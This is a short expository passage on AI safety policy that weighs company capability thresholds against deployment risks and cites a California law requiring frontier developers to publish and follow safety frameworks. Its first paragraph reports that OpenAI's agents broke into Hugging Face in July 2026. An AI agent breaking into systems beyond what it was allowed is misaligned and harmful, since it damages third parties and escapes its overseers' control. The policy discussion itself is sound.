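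Capability thresholds can miss danger that comes from how people deploy a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. The number of agents, the missing filters and the route to the internet all contributed, and a model's rating measures none of them. Supporters of thresholds can answer that a threshold only determines when stronger safeguards are required, and that those safeguards can include limits on deployment, as Astra's do. They can also point out that deployment rules do little against someone who steals the model and ignores them.

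Company thresholds also leave developers to judge their own models, a conflict of interest that outside law can reduce. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that California has a law requiring safety protocols for large frontier models. The law also obliges large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, though they can still choose lenient thresholds.
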